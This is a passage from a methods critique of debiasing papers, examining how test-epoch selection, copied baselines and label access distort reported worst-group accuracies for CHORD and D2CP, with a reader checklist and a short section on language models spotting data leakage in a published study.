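None of the four teams states that it picked the best test epoch. But a method with a last-epoch rule can still use the validation set. CHORD retrains its classifier on the validation images, which helps on Waterbirds. According to Zhao, He and colleagues, the Waterbirds validation set has 467 landbirds on land and 466 over water, and 133 waterbirds in each habitat. The background therefore doesn't predict the label, and CHORD can learn from unbiased images without bias labels. Its 93.1% worst-group accuracy is not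 directly comparable with the score of a method trained only on the biased training set. CHORD doesn't get this advantage on CelebA because the validation set there is imbalanced, with 182 blond men and 2,874 blond women.

Copying scores from other papers can also distort a comparison. Zhao, He and colleagues list a CelebA score of 88.3% for group DRO, the same score that Sagawa and colleagues got by stopping after a small fixed number of epochs, whereas D2CP selects on validation accuracy. For group DRO on Waterbirds, Zhao, He and colleagues list 86.5%, while both papers by Li and colleagues list 91.4%. D2CP scores 90.8%, so whether it beats group DRO depends on which published figure is copied.

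Sebra's table may also contain scores chosen under another rule. Kappiyath and colleagues use the smiling task from *Echoes* and report a worst-group accuracy of 35.5% for LfF, the same as LfF's last-epoch score in *Echoes*. A single match is weak evidence, but if they did copy the figure, they compared LfF's last-epoch score with the score of their own method, which had a labelled validation set for tuning.

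Papers can disagree about whether a method uses bias labels. In the NSF paper, Li and colleagues mark Just Train Twice as needing no bias labels for validation. In the CHORD paper, Li and colleagues list the same four worst-group scores but mark the method as needing those labels. The second marking makes Just Train Twice a less suitable comparison for NSF and CHORD, since it did far worse when Idrissi and colleagues selected models without bias labels.

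CHORD takes the better of two scores for each rival method, which guards against the suspicion that the rivals' performance was understated. Taking the maximum of two noisy scores favours the rivals slightly, so a lead by CHORD is more convincing. However, this doesn't put all the methods under one selection rule, and it doesn't make the ranking of the rivals among themselves any more reliable.

### A checklist for readers

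1. Do the authors state a selection rule? If not, the score may come from the best test epoch, and it is safest to read it as an upper bound.
2. Is there a validation split? Without one, the authors had to fix the last epoch in advance or use the test set.
3. Which labels does the rule need, and does the table compare only methods with the same access to labels?
4. Who produced the baseline scores? A copied score comes with the selection rule, network and tuning of its original paper.
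5. Are the baseline scores plausible? A rival that does worse than ERM, or worse than a classifier that reads only the cue, may have had no proper tuning.
6. How large is the lead compared with the spread over seeds, and how many test images does it amount to?
7. Does the published code reach the score at the last epoch?

Standard deviations can also reveal errors in a table. For ERM on UrbanCars, Kappiyath and colleagues report 97.6% accuracy on data like the training set and 33.2% on the worst group, both with a standard deviation of 0.86. The two standard deviations are also identical for LfF (2.40) and a third method (0.89). Three exact matches between such different measures probably come from a copying mistake.

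The last item on the list takes the most work. A reader should first rerun ERM, because a mismatch there means the set-up differs from the published one, as it did in the rerun of LfF on Colored MNIST. If ERM matches, and the method's published score agrees with the rerun's best-epoch accuracy but is well above its last-epoch accuracy, the authors probably reported the best epoch.

### The checklist applied to D2CP

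Zhao, He and colleagues state their selection rule clearly, and all four of their datasets have a validation split. They present D2CP as needing no group labels, but computing worst-group validation accuracy requires groups of some kind. D2CP infers groups for the validation images as well as the training images, so they could have selected without true group labels. If they used the true labels, D2CP belongs in a different part of their table. They also list Just Train Twice among the methods without group labels, but it would not belong there under the CHORD paper's classification.

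The copied baselines are a more serious problem. D2CP uses ViT-B/16, a pretrained transformer network for images. The copied scores for Just Train Twice on Waterbirds and CelebA match those in the NSF paper, where Li and colleagues report using ResNet-50. In D2CP's ablation study, the version without debiasing reaches 67.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, while the NSF paper lists 47.2% for ERM. Some of D2CP's lead over the copied scores could therefore come from the network and how it was trained rather than from debiasing.

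One of the team's reruns also looks wrong. On their two-class version of Colored MNIST, they report a mean accuracy of 52.5% for MaskTune, a rival method. A classifier that reads only colour would get 99.1%, based on their counts of test images, and one that always gives the same answer would get up to 51.4%. MaskTune evidently learned almost nothing in this rerun, so this score doesn't show how well the method works.

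The next table compares D2CP's lead over the best earlier method without group labels with the size of the rarest test group. The last column assumes that this group is the worst-performing one. The paper doesn't report which group is worst, and on Waterbirds the two waterbird groups are equally small.

| Dataset | D2CP's lead (points) | Images in the rarest test group | Lead in images |
|---|---|---|---|
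| Waterbirds | 0.93 | 642 | 6 |
| CelebA | 0.70 | 180 | 1.3 |
| MetaShift | 4.70 | 65 | 3 |
| Colored MNIST | 1.49 | 46 | 0.7 |

On Colored MNIST, the average lead amounts to less than one image. Assuming three runs per method, the 95% interval for the lead includes zero on both Waterbirds (about −0.5 to 2.3 points) and Colored MNIST (about −2.8 to 5.8 points). On MetaShift, the lead exceeds the variation between runs but amounts to about three images. The table gives no standard deviation for the strongest rival on CelebA.

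The standard deviations also need checking. The main table and the appendix list the same mean scores for D2CP on MetaShift, but with deviations of 1.13 and 1.39. On Colored MNIST the deviations are 1.20 and 0.98. Both pairs differ by a factor of about 1.22, or √(3/2). With three runs, dividing the sum of squared deviations by two instead of three increases the standard deviation by this factor. With so few runs, authors should state which formula they used.

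Zhao, He and colleagues don't report last-epoch scores, so a reader would have to run the code to check the final item.

The table supports the claim that D2CP improves greatly on the team's own undebiased version with the same type of network, from 75.0% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 67.4% to 91.8% on CelebA. It is unclear whether D2CP is better than the other methods, because its leads over them are small and most of their scores come from different set-ups.

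### Language models as checkers

Language models can help with the parts of this work that need only the paper itself. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models the same prompt and the same published study, which reported 99% accuracy at recognising body gestures from drone video. The prompt asked each model to look for data leakage, meaning test information that enters training or selection. All six models found that the same six people probably appeared in both the training and the test data.

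Only one of them, GLM-5, also flagged that the researchers had kept the weights with the highest test accuracy, although the researchers had disclosed this. GLM-5 rated both flaws as critical, but the second probably mattered much less. The test set had about 987 samples and training lasted 50 epochs, so at 99.1% accuracy, chance error would add at most 0.7 points on average to the best epoch's accuracy. The accuracy curves were also nearly flat by the end, so selecting the epoch by test accuracy could add little.

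Varga's experiment tested the models on one flawed paper and no sound ones, and the prompt told them what kind of problem to look for, so it can't show how often they would raise a false alarm. The details in their answers also need checking. GLM-5 put the dataset at about 9,669 samples, but the counts for the ten gestures add up to 9,869. Asking a model directly about the selection rule is safer, since five of the six missed it when the prompt asked about leakage in general.
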